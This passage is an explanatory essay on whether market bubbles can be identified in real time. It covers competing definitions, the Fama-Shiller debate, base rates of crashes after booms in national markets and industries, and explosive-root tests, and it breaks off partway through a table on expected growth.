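# Can a market bubble be identified in real time? Past episodes and the records of investors who called them

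## State what a bubble call claims, so that it can be checked

A bubble is a rise in an asset's price far beyond what the asset's future income justifies. People apply the word to shares, houses, commodities and currencies, and the usual examples range from Dutch tulip bulbs in the 1630s to internet shares in the late 1990s. According to *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), the Nobel lecture of the Yale economist Robert Shiller, the word became popular around 1720, at the end of a European share boom known as the Mississippi Bubble. Whether the famous cases were bubbles is still disputed. In *Bursting the Bubble* (2021), a sceptical survey of the research, DeRosa argues that many of them rest on bad history or have a credible rational explanation.

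A bubble call is a public statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that a market is in a bubble or is about to crash. Several calls in November 2026 concerned artificial intelligence. The economist Jared Bernstein called the AI boom "probably a bubble" in *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian, who had said "not yet" in January, put the chance that a bubble already existed at 70%. Checking either statement requires a definition of "bubble", and economists use the word in at least three ways.

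### Three meanings of the word

The most common academic meaning compares the price with fundamental value: what the asset is worth on the income its owner can expect, after a discount for time and risk. For a share the income is dividends, and the value is

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where D₁ is the dividend expected next year, D₂ the one expected the year after, and r the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for bearing the risk. If dividends grow for ever at a constant rate g, lower than r, the sum shrinks to V = D₁/(r − g). Take a share that will pay $5 next year, with r at 7%:

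- Growth of 2% a year: V = 5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $100.
- Growth of 3% a year: V = 5/(0.07 − 0.03) = $125.

Raising the assumed rate of future growth by one percentage point can raise an asset's estimated value by a quarter, from $100 to $125. Future growth is unknown, so a buyer who pays $125 could be overpaying by 25% or paying the right price.

Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, uses a stricter definition. His prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Under this definition, investors must have made a mistake, and somebody must have been able to forecast the fall.

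Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, uses the theory of "rational bubbles" to point out that a market could be in a bubble on the value meaning even if a search for predictable declines found nothing. Suppose the $100 share sells for $120, so $20 of the price has no income behind it, and each year there is a 10% chance that the $20 vanishes. Investors who require 7% will still hold the share if the $20 grows to about $23.80 in a year when it survives, because a 90% chance of $23.80 is worth about $21.40, which is $20 plus 7%. The price exceeds the value as long as the bubble lasts, but the expected return is an ordinary 7% and no decline is predictable. Theorists have found strict limits on such bubbles (they cannot occur, for instance, in an asset whose price has a ceiling) but have not ruled them out.

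The third meaning depends only on prices, not on value or rationality. The financial historian William Goetzmann, whose work DeRosa describes, defines a bubble as a boom followed by a crash, in which a market doubles within one year or within three, then halves in the following year or over the following five. Anyone with a price record can apply this definition, but only after the fall has happened, so calling a bubble in this sense beforehand means forecasting a crash. The definition also includes cases where the boom was reasonable and bad news then changed the prospects.

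### Why naming is easy afterwards and hard before

Almost any price history resembles a bubble when viewed in hindsight around its peak. The finance theorist Stephen Ross showed this with a simulation that DeRosa recounts. Ross generated ten years of daily prices, with 200 trading days a year, from a random walk in which each day's change was independent of the last and there was no upward or downward drift. He then found the highest price, took the 100 days before it and the 100 days after, and ran standard regressions for trends and for persistence in the price changes. Across 1,000 repetitions, the regressions found statistically significant patterns that were not in the underlying process. Choosing a window around the maximum created these patterns, because prices must on balance have risen before it, at an increasing rate, and fallen after it. An investor during those ten years could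 not have known which day was the top.

If a bubble means a price above fundamental value, it is hard to identify on the day because fundamental value is not observed. In a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler defined bubbles as prices above a rational valuation, and Fama replied: "That's great, but what's the test of that?" Thaler answered that clean tests exist only in unusual parts of the market, such as closed-end funds. A closed-end fund's shares trade on an exchange, so their price can differ from the published value of what the fund owns. A fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which held no Cuban securities, had long sold at 10 to 15% less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced a relaxation of relations with Cuba, it jumped to a premium of about 70%, with no change in the holdings. Fama did not defend the price but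 called the case an anecdote. Thaler conceded that for something like the housing market there is only a suspicion and no proof.

Everywhere else the analyst has to supply the value from a model, so any test of mispricing is also a test of the model, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. If the $5 share trades at $125 and an analyst's model gives $100, either the price or the model may be wrong. The model would also give $125 if growth were 3%, or if investors required a return of 6% instead of 7%. The analyst cannot tell from the gap between the two numbers which is wrong. Academic tests have the same problem. Institutional Investor gives the example of the capital asset pricing model, under which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the whole market. The data contradict the combined claim that this model holds and that markets are efficient,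 but researchers cannot tell from them which half is false. There is also no trusted model to use instead. Fama told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that the capital asset pricing model is "terrible in practice" and that testing any such model takes a lifetime of data. Wang and Chen (2026) accept in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that their own framework for judging AI shares has the same problem, since a share that looks expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have left out some source of growth.

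In practice, people use valuation ratios as a proxy for overpricing. The best known is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides a share price index by the average of ten years of inflation-adjusted earnings. Averaging limits how much a single recession or record year can distort the figure. When CAPE is far above its past level, investors are paying an unusually large amount for each dollar of past profit. This is evidence of a bubble only if we assume that future growth and required returns will resemble those of the past.

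### Fama's challenge and Shiller's answer

Fama's objection to the word "bubble" is mainly empirical. If strong irrational rises led to predictable falls, some indicator available at the time should sometimes reliably forecast a negative return. In his lecture, Fama reports that none does. In the results Engsted quotes from it, forecasts based on dividend yields (dividends divided by price) were never more than two standard errors below zero, so chance could account for the negative ones. Forecasts based on short-term interest rates did no better. Fama concluded that confident statements about bubbles are "based on beliefs, not reliable evidence" (quoted by Alpha Architect). In the 2016 debate he set a test that applies to any forecaster. He wanted "a systematic way of identifying them", and the method has to predict that the rise will end.

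The evidence is less one-sided than the lecture implies. Engsted cites regressions that John Campbell and Shiller published in 2001, in which valuation ratios pointed to negative real returns on US shares over the following ten years.

Shiller defines a bubble as a social epidemic in which "news of price increases spurs investor enthusiasm which spreads by psychological contagion", drawing in people who doubt the investment but envy those who have profited. This definition does not require a sudden collapse. Shiller calls the notion that bubbles always burst suddenly and for good "silly", and notes that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all inflated again within a few years.

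If bubbles deflate slowly, the tests that Fama relies on will tend to miss them. If a market is 30% above its value and half of the excess disappears every five years, the correction at first takes roughly 0.3% a month off a price that commonly moves by 4% in a month. That is hard to detect with a regression on monthly returns. Shiller argues that checking prices every minute does not help, because detection depends on how many years the data cover. He therefore proposed comparing the swings in share prices with the swings in the dividends that companies later paid. Prices moved far more than the dividends could justify, and Shiller took this excess volatility as a sign that most movements in the market as a whole have little to do with news about future income.

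In his debate with Thaler, Fama replied that Shiller's calculation held the required return, r, constant. Fama believes that people become much more averse to risk in bad times and less averse in good ones, and if r changes, V changes even when dividends do not. The joint-hypothesis problem therefore applies to Shiller's test too. The economist John Cochrane, Fama's son-in-law, grants that the volatility tests were important. But Cochrane (2013) wants theories of irrational expectations that data could reject. Without them, he argues, explanations based on crowd psychology are only stories told after the event.

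Well-informed traders may not push an excessive price down, because short selling is risky and expensive. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later. Someone who shorts a share at $100 and buys it back at $60 gains $40, minus the fee for borrowing it. If the share rises to $300 instead, the loss is $200, and losses have no upper limit. In some models the optimists therefore set the price, and in one that Engsted describes, rational investors knowingly hold overpriced shares for a while, hoping to sell before the price falls. Fama agrees that shorting shares is very expensive, but told Walker that such costs need not make a market inefficient.

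Fama and Shiller are closer on timing than their reputations suggest. Fama thinks the fall can't be predicted, and the slow epidemic Shiller describes doesn't imply a date for it. Even a reader who accepts Shiller's whole account can't infer anything from the word "bubble" about what prices will do next year.

### The four parts of a call

A call can contain up to four parts: the label ("this is a bubble"), the direction (prices will fall), the size of the fall, and the date by which it will happen. Many contain only the label and the direction. No path of prices can contradict such a call, so none can confirm it either. Suppose a strategist writes in January 2030, with a share index at 100, that the market is a bubble and will end badly. If the index slips to 85 by the summer, the strategist can claim to have been right. If it climbs to 180 over four years and then drops to 130, the strategist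 can claim to have been early. If it is still climbing in 2036, the strategist can say that the bubble has grown.

If the strategist writes that the index, now at 100, will fall below 60 before the end of January 2032, anyone can check the forecast two years later. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) defines a crash as a 40% fall within two years. Forecasters can choose other thresholds, but they have to choose them beforehand.

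The size of the fall also needs a starting point. If an index is at 100 on the day of a warning, rises to 180 and then falls to 108, its drawdown (the fall from its peak) is 40%, but someone who bought on the day of the warning is still 8% ahead, before dividends. A forecaster who predicts a 40% fall but doesn't specify whether it is from the peak or from today's level can later claim whichever fits the outcome better.

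Lamont stated a probability, which is better than a bare assertion, but his 70% is the probability that the label "bubble" applies. Scoring such a call would require a probability that prices fall by a given amount by a given date. It would also require many such forecasts, because no single outcome can refute a 70% chance.

The label "bubble" needs its own evidence, separate from whether prices later fall. Prices may fall 40% when predicted because of a war that nobody foresaw, in which case the price forecast was right even though the diagnosis was wrong. An overpriced market can also return to fair value without a crash if prices stay flat for ten years while dividends catch up.

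### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once a call states a size and a date, it can be scored. If a crash arrives within the stated time, the call is a hit. If none arrives, it is a false alarm. A crash that the forecaster did not warn of is a miss. All three counts matter, because a forecaster who warns more often can get more hits but will usually raise more false alarms too. Suppose someone predicts every January that a crash will come within the year, and two crashes occur in twenty years. That forecaster has two hits, no misses and eighteen false alarms, but a reader who hears only about the crashes will think the record perfect. This is why Fama, in a passage of his Nobel lecture that DeRosa quotes, demands the forecaster's entire record and the records of all the other forecasters one might have picked beforehand.

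False alarms are common in the press as well. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that economists at Cambridge and London Business School used a language model to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. They found excessive warnings, a habit they call "crying wolf". Their index nonetheless picked out many known episodes, including the dot-com boom. Warnings were informative when their intensity rose well above its past level, since some warnings are always present.

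Counting hits and false alarms also has a weakness, which the economist Scott Sumner illustrated with a thought experiment published on Econlib in August 2023. Sumner, who thinks that bubbles do not exist, imagines that the economist Tyler Cowen calls a different asset a bubble in each of the next 99 months, and that each one promptly goes to zero. Cowen's only false alarm is a real earlier post that called Bitcoin a bubble when it cost $30. An investor who ignored all the warnings and put $30 into each of the 100 assets would still have turned $3,000 into nearly $30,000, because Bitcoin had risen about a thousandfold. A short seller who shorted $30 of each asset would have gained $2,970 on the 99 correct calls and lost almost $30,000 on Bitcoin. Sumner concludes that the forecaster with 99 correct calls was wrong about what matters to an investor.

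The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assets. A commenter on the post replaced Bitcoin with Sydney property, which had only doubled. With the other 99 investments worthless, the investor lost 98% of the money. Sumner granted that the example was artificial and worked best if all the assets were as speculative as Bitcoin, and that 99 correct calls in a row against companies like Ford or Boeing would be impressive. Sumner also said it would count as evidence for bubbles if funds that invest on bubble theories consistently beat index funds, which hold the whole market.

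The thought experiment is less persuasive for a call on a national share market, because a broad index does not multiply a thousandfold in ten years, so one false alarm cannot wipe out the value of 99 correct calls. A false alarm can still cost a good deal. If an investor sells at 100 on a warning and the index rises to 180 before crashing to 108, the investor avoids the crash but would have done better to ignore the warning.

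## Begin with how often booms have ended in crashes

Readers can compare a dated crash forecast with a base rate, the share of comparable past booms that ended in such a crash. Memory is a poor guide to that share because people retell the booms that collapsed and forget the others. As an example of a boom that kept going, Greenwood and colleagues give US health-care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa, doubled in 1602. An investor who sold in 1603 would have missed a 20-year boom, and Goetzmann (2015) notes in *Bubble Investing* that the shares did not fall back to their old price until 1683.

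The share of booms that ended in crashes depends heavily on which booms count as comparable. For markets or industries whose prices had doubled, published figures run from under 5% to over 50%. These figures come mainly from three studies, which all define a bubble as a price boom followed by a crash, without testing whether prices had risen above fundamental value.

### Whole stock markets

Goetzmann used yearly returns, in inflation-adjusted or dollar terms, from 41 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014. The sample includes markets that wars and revolutions closed. Where a government seized the shares, as in Poland, Goetzmann recorded a loss of 99%. Leaving such markets out would have made booms look safer than they were.

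Goetzmann's sample covers 3,514 market-years, and the market doubled within the calendar year in 58 of them. In the following year, the market lost at least half its value in four of the 58 cases and doubled again in another four. Goetzmann also counted doublings over three years to include the US booms of the 1920s and 1990s.

| Starting point | Halved in the next year | At half or less after five years | At double or more after five years |
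|---|---|---|---|
| One-year doubling (58 cases) | 6.9% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Any year | 2.1% | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Three-year doubling (346 cases) | 4.6% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Any three-year period | 2.0% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

Markets that had doubled in one year were about three times as likely as usual to halve in the next, but more than 90% did not. Markets that had doubled over three years were barely more likely than usual to be at half the price five years later. These figures come from the December 2015 revision of Goetzmann's paper. Other texts quote a different number because the abstract of his October draft gave the chance that a market lost its gains after doubling as "about 10%". *Market Bubbles* (Nesvisky, 2016), a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, also gives 10%, but for three-year doublings.

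None of the 58 one-year doublings happened in the United States, where the largest one-year gain in the data was 56%. Most were in emerging markets, and others were in countries at war or recovering from it. Anyone who applies the 6.9% to New York is therefore relying on evidence from places like Argentina in 1979 and Germany in 1940.

The five-year figures also miss many crashes, because they record only where a market stood at the end of the fifth year. US shares doubled in the three years to the end of 1928, then lost 60% of their value by the end of 1931. Two years later they had recovered to 36% below their 1928 level, so the 1929 crash does not count as a halving. The dot-com crash doesn't count either when measured from the three-year doubling that ended in 1997. The market rose another 46% by the end of 1999, and at the end of 2002 it was only 15% below its level at the end of 1997.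 After 10 of the 58 one-year doublings (17%), the market was at half its post-doubling level or lower at the end of year five. After 16 of them (28%), it was that low at the end of at least one of the five years.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, studied a single country over a much longer period. They used a monthly price index of 100 large US companies, without dividends, and counted a boom as a bubble if prices later lost the entire gain. Prices therefore have to fall by a third from their peak after a 50% boom, and by half after a doubling.

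| Gain over three years | Cases | Further gain of the same size within five years | Full reversal within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% or more | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% or more | 65 | 7 | 10 |

In their discussion, Goetzmann and colleagues write that further booms were more likely than full reversals "at every threshold". Their counts contradict this for doublings, where full reversals outnumber further doublings by ten to seven. At the 50% threshold the claim holds over five years, but this is a weak result because an index can gain 50% in that time by growing only 8.4% a year. The claim fails over one year, when 50% booms were followed by 23 full reversals and 14 further booms.

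The ten-to-seven result is weak too. The study starts a new three-year window every month, so one long boom can appear dozens of times, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn that the seventeen outcomes may reflect only one or two episodes. They also note that the US market grew from a minor market into the world's dominant one over the period, whereas an investor in St Petersburg in 1910 would have been wrong to rely on a similar record of recoveries.

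### Single industries

A national index mixes booming industries with dull ones. In the late 1920s utility shares soared while railroad shares languished, and in the late 1990s internet companies far outran everything else. Greenwood and colleagues therefore studied 48 US industries, using monthly returns from 1926 to 2014. Their screen flags an industry in the first month in which its shares have

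- returned at least 100% over two years,
- beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years, and
- returned at least 50% over five years, which excludes recoveries from an earlier slump.

The screen excludes industries with fewer than ten firms and cannot flag the same industry twice within two years. A crash is a drawdown of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the flag.

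The screen found 40 booms between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. On average, the 40 industries returned 7% in the year after they were flagged and nothing over two years. The market also returned nothing over those two years, so an investor who moved from each flagged industry into the market would have gained nothing on average, which supports Fama on this point.

Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, losing 42% over two years. The other 19 gained 46%, which kept the average return from falling below the market's. Prices in the industries that crashed rose a further 30% on average, over about six months, before they peaked, which is why shorting software and hardware shares in 1999 was so dangerous. Shares in precious-metal companies, flagged in December 1979, more than doubled again over nine months and then fell by 48%, but still ended the two years 9% above their price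 when flagged.

The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with lower and higher thresholds. An industry had to pass each threshold both in total return and in return relative to the market. They did the same for broader industry sectors in 38 other countries, using data from 1985 to 2014.

| Two-year gain, in total and above the market | US booms | US booms that crashed | Foreign booms | Foreign booms that crashed |
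|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The foreign results resemble the American ones, but they are not a fully independent test, because booms cross borders. The screen picked up the dot-com boom in ten countries. It flagged Germany in March 1998, 23 months before the peak, and Switzerland exactly at the peak.

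The American cases overlap as well. Four of the 21 crashes followed flags in 1928 and 1929, and five followed flags in 1999 and 2000. Grouped by date, the 21 crashes come from about eight periods. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their standard errors for booms that began in the same year, but no adjustment can make eight periods as informative as 21 independent crashes.

Goetzmann and colleagues applied almost the same screen to US data up to 2024 and found 48 booms. They found 52 more in returns that the Cowles Commission, an economic research body, had compiled for 68 industries from 1871 to 1938. In both samples, prices were flat on average after the boom. The older sample is a useful check because Greenwood and colleagues had not chosen their thresholds with nineteenth-century data in mind, although the two samples overlap from 1926 to 1938, which includes the boom and crash of 1929.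 The comparison is of average price paths, so it supports the finding about average returns more directly than it supports the 53%.

The two teams disagree about whether a boom also predicts further booms. Greenwood and colleagues report that large booms made crashes more likely, but not further booms. In their data, 20% of industries gained another 40% over Treasury bills in the two years after a 50% run-up, and 18% did so after a 100% run-up. Goetzmann and colleagues found that both crashes and further booms became more common after an industry had doubled within twelve months. In their view, a boom is mostly a sign that an industry's price has become volatile in both directions.

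Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. In the data from 1926 to 2024, industries that had doubled in twelve months did much worse than usual in the following year. Once Goetzmann and colleagues subtracted the market's return, however, their average return was slightly better than usual. Industry booms have tended to occur near the end of market-wide rallies, so much of the later loss came from a fall in the whole market. Greenwood and colleagues compared industries with equally volatile prices and still found far more crashes among those that had doubled, so volatility does not fully explain the crashes.

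### What distinguished the booms that crashed

An investor looking at an industry that has doubled knows more than its price. Greenwood and colleagues compared the 21 booms that crashed with the 19 that did not, using eleven characteristics that anyone could have measured in the month of the flag. Several differed clearly:

- **Rising volatility.** Greenwood and colleagues ranked industries by how much their shares moved from day to day. Those that later crashed had climbed about 9 percentile points in a year, while the others had slipped by about 3.
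- **Share issuance.** In the crash group, 34% of firms had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% in the past year, against 22% in the other group. Companies have a reason to sell new shares when they think the price is high, though they also do so to pay for real investment.
- **Acceleration.** This is the two-year gain minus the gain in the first of the two years. It averaged 123 percentage points before crashes and 91 otherwise, so the booms that crashed had gained more of their rise recently.
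- **New firms against old.** In the crash group younger companies had outperformed older ones. In the other group they had lagged slightly.
- **The price of the whole market.** The market's CAPE averaged 25 before crashes and 19 before continued booms.

Trading volume, which many accounts of the dot-com years emphasise, was high in all the booms and slightly higher in those that did not crash, so it did not help identify the ones that would. Sales growth did not distinguish the American cases either. Nearly all of these industries were selling more each year, so strong sales do not show that a boom is safe.

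If none of the eleven characteristics tested had any connection with crashes and they varied independently, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In the US data, only acceleration remained significant after this correction, and only at the looser 10% level. In the foreign data, the level of volatility, acceleration, CAPE and the ratio of the companies' book value to their market price all passed.

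A milder correction allows for the possibility that about a tenth of the reported findings are flukes. Six characteristics passed it in the US data and eight in the foreign data. Share issuance passed in both, although the foreign difference, tested on its own, was too small to rule out chance.

Investors can predict a crash correctly and still not profit from it. Greenwood and colleagues found it "virtually impossible" to beat the market over one year by leaving flagged industries, because even correct warnings came about six months too early. Over two years, leaving flagged industries that also had several of the warning signs improved returns, especially for investors who moved into cash instead of other shares. The market-wide pattern matters here too, since after the milder correction four characteristics still predicted how US industries performed relative to cash, but none predicted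 how they performed relative to the market. In the foreign data, some characteristics did predict performance relative to the market.

Greenwood and colleagues conclude that they "can still identify bubbles in Fama's sense", though they concede that the cases are few and the thresholds somewhat arbitrary. That conclusion is fair if it means that some booms are visibly more dangerous than others, but Fama also asked that the method predict an end to the rise. The screen can give only the odds of a crash, since 19 of the 40 booms did not crash within two years. It also cannot date the peak, which came between zero and 17 months after the flag in the booms that did crash. Greenwood and colleagues accept that higher crash rates alone do not settle whether markets are efficient, since bad news can also end a reasonable boom.

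### Why 7% and 53% are both right

Articles can report very different crash rates after prices double because they define booms and crashes differently. Of the national markets that doubled in a calendar year, 7% halved in the next. Of the industries that doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points, 53% then fell at least 40% from a later peak within two years.

It matters whether a crash is measured in a company, an industry or a national index, because diversification dampens falls. An industry can collapse while gains elsewhere hold up the national index. Chipmakers' shares provided an example in 2026. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, since updated) reports that the main US chip index had dropped about 24% from its June high by 19 October, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies was still up for the year. At the market's low on 5 November, according to 24/7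 Wall St.'s *Chip stocks' hidden bear market* (2026), the S&P 500 was 6% below its peak, Nvidia 26% and Intel 64%. A prediction that "AI shares" would fall by 40% would have been right by that date if judged by Intel, but wrong if judged by Nvidia.

A fall of 40% is also more common than a fall of 50%, and either is more likely over two years than over one. The point from which the fall is measured matters at least as much. US real-estate shares, flagged in May 1968, rose 76% in a year and then lost 52% from their peak. After two years they were 16% below their price at the flag. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash, but it would not be one under Goetzmann's method, which compares price levels at fixed dates. Greenwood and colleagues say their results look more alarming than Goetzmann's because of this difference in measurement and the difference in samples.

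The studies agree more closely when each crash rate is compared with its background rate. An industry boom raised the chance of a crash from 14% to 53%, nearly fourfold. A one-year doubling of a national market raised the chance of a halving from 2.1% to 6.9%, slightly more than threefold. A three-year doubling raised it less, from 2.0% to 4.6%. Booms made crashes more likely in each case, but the chance of a crash after a boom depended mostly on how common such falls were to begin with.

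### From a comparison group to a probability

Suppose a strategist writes in January 2030 that an index of battery makers, now at 100, will fall below 60 before the end of January 2032. The index has returned 130% over the past two years, compared with 20% for the whole market.

The forecast concerns an industry, so it starts with the industry counts. The battery makers have beaten the market by 110 percentage points, which meets the 100% threshold for a boom but not the 125% threshold. Of the 40 US booms that met the 100% threshold, 21 (53%) crashed within two years. The rate for foreign sectors is almost the same, at 50%.

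But 53% is the chance of a 40% fall from a peak, and the strategist has predicted a 40% fall from today's level. Greenwood and colleagues list, for each crash, how far prices rose after the flag and how far they then fell. Software shares, for example, rose 59% and then lost 60%, which left them at 1.59 × 0.40 = 0.64 of their price at the flag. By the same calculation, prices fell to 60% or less of their level at the flag in 14 of the 21 crashes. The base rate for the strategist's forecast is therefore 14 out of 40, or 35%.

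If the 40 booms had been independent, 14 out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 50%. They were not independent, so the range should be wider. The warning signs can move the estimate within that range. A figure above 35% is reasonable if the battery makers have been issuing many new shares and most of the rise came in the past year, and a lower one is reasonable if the rise was steady and few firms issued shares. Greenwood and colleagues report average differences between the two groups, not a probability for each combination of signs, so how much to adjust the estimate is a matter of judgement.

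A strategist who puts the chance of a crash at 35% is only repeating the historical rate. To justify an estimate of 90%, the strategist needs strong evidence specific to battery makers.

The answer is different for a whole national market that has doubled in three years. In Goetzmann's data, 4.6% of such markets halved in the next year. A market that halves has fallen by more than 40%, so the chance of a fall that large within two years is at least about 5%. The published counts don't show how much higher it is, but nothing in them justifies applying the 35% found for industries.

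The crash rate depends on how a forecaster narrows the comparison group to match the present case. The screen flagged computer software three times. The shares gained 128% in the two years after the 1978 flag, gained 42% after the 1992 flag and crashed after the 1999 flag, so software booms give one crash in three. Booms flagged in 1999 and 2000 give five crashes in five. A forecaster who chooses between these groups after forming an opinion can support almost any number. A fair comparison uses a group that the forecaster would have accepted before seeing its crash rate. Adding a second reasonable group shows how much the answer depends on the choice.

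### Booms that the industry screen misses

The screen can calculate odds only for the booms it detects. None of the 40 US booms it flagged came between October 1980 and October 1992, so an investor who checked it in September 1987, a month before one of the largest stock market crashes in American history, would have found no US industry on the list of recent booms.

Japan's boom of the late 1980s is also missing. The only Japanese case Greenwood and colleagues found is from the dot-com boom. Their foreign data begin in October 1985, so the screen could not have flagged any foreign sector before October 1987, and 88% of the observations date from 1996 or later.

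Late data explain part of the Japanese gap, but the requirement that an industry beat the market would make such booms hard to find in any data. Let w be the industry's share of the whole market's value at the start of the two years, X its return, and Y the return on all other shares. The market returns wX + (1 − w)Y, so the industry beats the market by

X − [wX + (1 − w)Y] = (1 − w)(X − Y).

To pass the screen, an industry's return has to exceed the market's by 100 percentage points. When the industry and the market rise together, this gap stays small however large the boom becomes. If every industry in a country returned between 90% and 150% over two years and the market as a whole returned 120%, share prices would have more than doubled overall, but the best industry would be only 30 points ahead of the market, so none would pass.

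The formula also shows that a large industry needs a higher return than a small one to pass the screen, because its own rise lifts the market it is compared with. If all other shares return 20%, an industry that starts with 5% of the market's value needs a return of about 125%, while one that starts with 40% needs about 187%.

Greenwood and colleagues had good reasons for the rule. It keeps a general rally from filling the sample with dozens of industries that all doubled together. A study of the whole US market would also have had few cases, because the market has returned more than 100% within two years only three times since 1925. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis using total returns alone and found similar results. But the absence of flagged industries is no reassurance about the market as a whole.

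Goetzmann's counts avoid this problem because they compare each market only with its own past. Explosive-root tests, which look for accelerating growth in a price, avoid it too. But Japan's 1980s boom is not among Goetzmann's bubbles either. Whenever the Japanese market doubled over three years in that decade, measured in inflation-adjusted dollars, it had not halved at the end of the fifth year.

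## Test prices and beliefs for signs of a bubble

The economists Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu introduced the best-known explosive-root test in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2011). Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu extended it in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015). Central banks and market practitioners have widely accepted the 2015 version, according to a research abstract reprinted in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025).

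The tests look for prices that grow increasingly faster than dividends. They are based on the theory of rational bubbles, in which investors hold an overpriced share only if they expect the excess to grow at the full required rate of return. Dividends usually grow more slowly than that, so a bubble that survives makes up more and more of the price, and price growth speeds up.

### The regression and its windows

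The analyst takes a series x, such as a monthly share index, and estimates how each value depends on the one before:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + (terms for recent changes in x) + uₜ

Here μ is a constant, uₜ is the surprise in month t, and the terms for recent changes absorb short-lived momentum. The test concerns δ. If δ is 1, the series is a random walk, in which each month's value is last month's plus a constant and a surprise. If δ is below 1, the series tends to return to an average. If δ is above 1, it moves away by growing amounts. For example, if δ is 1.03 and we ignore the other terms, an index at 100 gains 3 points in the first month and, a year later, about 4.3 points a month.

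Economists had long used this regression, known as the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test, to look for values of δ below 1. The bubble test has the same null hypothesis, δ = 1, but its alternative hypothesis is that δ is above 1, so it is called right-tailed.

The result depends on whether x is the price or its logarithm. A price that grows by a steady 1% a month is explosive, because each value is 1.01 times the last. Its logarithm rises in equal steps, which is a random walk with a constant. In logarithms, only a rising growth rate gives a δ above 1.

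The test statistic is the estimate of δ minus 1, divided by its standard error. To find the critical value, researchers simulate thousands of random walks, in which δ is 1, run the regression on each, and take the value that 95% of the resulting statistics fall below. For a single regression this value is slightly below zero, compared with 1.65 for a normal distribution, because the regression tends to underestimate δ in a random walk.

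A single regression over the whole sample can miss a boom that has already collapsed, since a rise followed by a fall looks like a return to an average. Phillips, Wu and Yu therefore repeat the regression as the data arrive:

1. Run it on an initial stretch of the data and record the statistic.
2. Add the next month and run it again, always from the same first month.
3. Date the start of the bubble to the first month in which the statistic rises above its critical value.
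4. Date the end to the first later month in which it drops back below, after a short minimum duration.

Because every window begins in the same month, an early boom and bust stays in all the later windows and can hide a second boom. Phillips, Shi and Yu solved this by moving the starting month too. For each month t, they run the regression on every window that ends at t and is long enough, and keep the largest statistic:

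BSADFₜ = the maximum of ADF(s, t) over all allowed starting months s

The largest of many statistics will often be high by chance, so the critical value has to be higher too. For a sample of T months, the test's shortest window is a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the sample, which is about 90 months for the 1,680 months from 1871 to 2010.

### What the alarms would have been worth

*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) reports that the 2011 method dates the Nasdaq bubble from June 1995 to September 2000. The Nasdaq Composite index peaked in March 2000, so the alarm began almost five years before the peak and ended six months after it. The index stood at about 930 at the end of June 1995, passed 5,000 at the peak and bottomed at about 1,114 in October 2002. An investor who sold at the first alarm and waited for the crash could never have bought back at a lower price, before adjusting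 for inflation.

Phillips, Shi and Yu applied their version to the ratio of price to dividends for the S&P 500 and its predecessors from 1871 to 2010. The main booms it picked out were around 1880, in 1928–29, in the mid-1950s, in 1986–87 and in the late 1990s. Only the 1928 alarm was followed by a fall of at least 40% within two years. That is a strict standard for a crash, because it excludes the index's fall of about a third in 1987 and its 49% fall between March 2000 and October 2002. But shares kept rising after the mid-1950s alarm, and their worst fall in the rest of that decade was about 22%.

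Some alarms will also be due to chance. If an analyst checks 1,590 months against a 95% critical value, a random walk should exceed it in about 80 of them. The test also flags accelerating falls, as it did in the 2008 collapse, so the analyst has to check whether the price was rising or falling.

### When fundamentals accelerate too

The main objection to these tests is that a company's income can grow explosively too. If a firm's profits rise by 10%, then 20%, then 40%, a share price that keeps pace will look explosive even if the stock isn't mispriced. Researchers usually respond by testing the ratio of price to dividends, which stays flat when the two rise together, or by testing dividends separately. Phillips, Wu and Yu tested dividends separately and found explosive growth in Nasdaq prices but not in Nasdaq dividends.

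The reply deals with growth that has already happened, but not with growth that investors expect. Under the constant-growth formula, the ratio of price to next year's dividend is 1/(r − g). Suppose that r is 7% and that good news raises expected growth, g, by half a percentage point each year, from 2% to 5%:

| Expected growth, g | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 5% |
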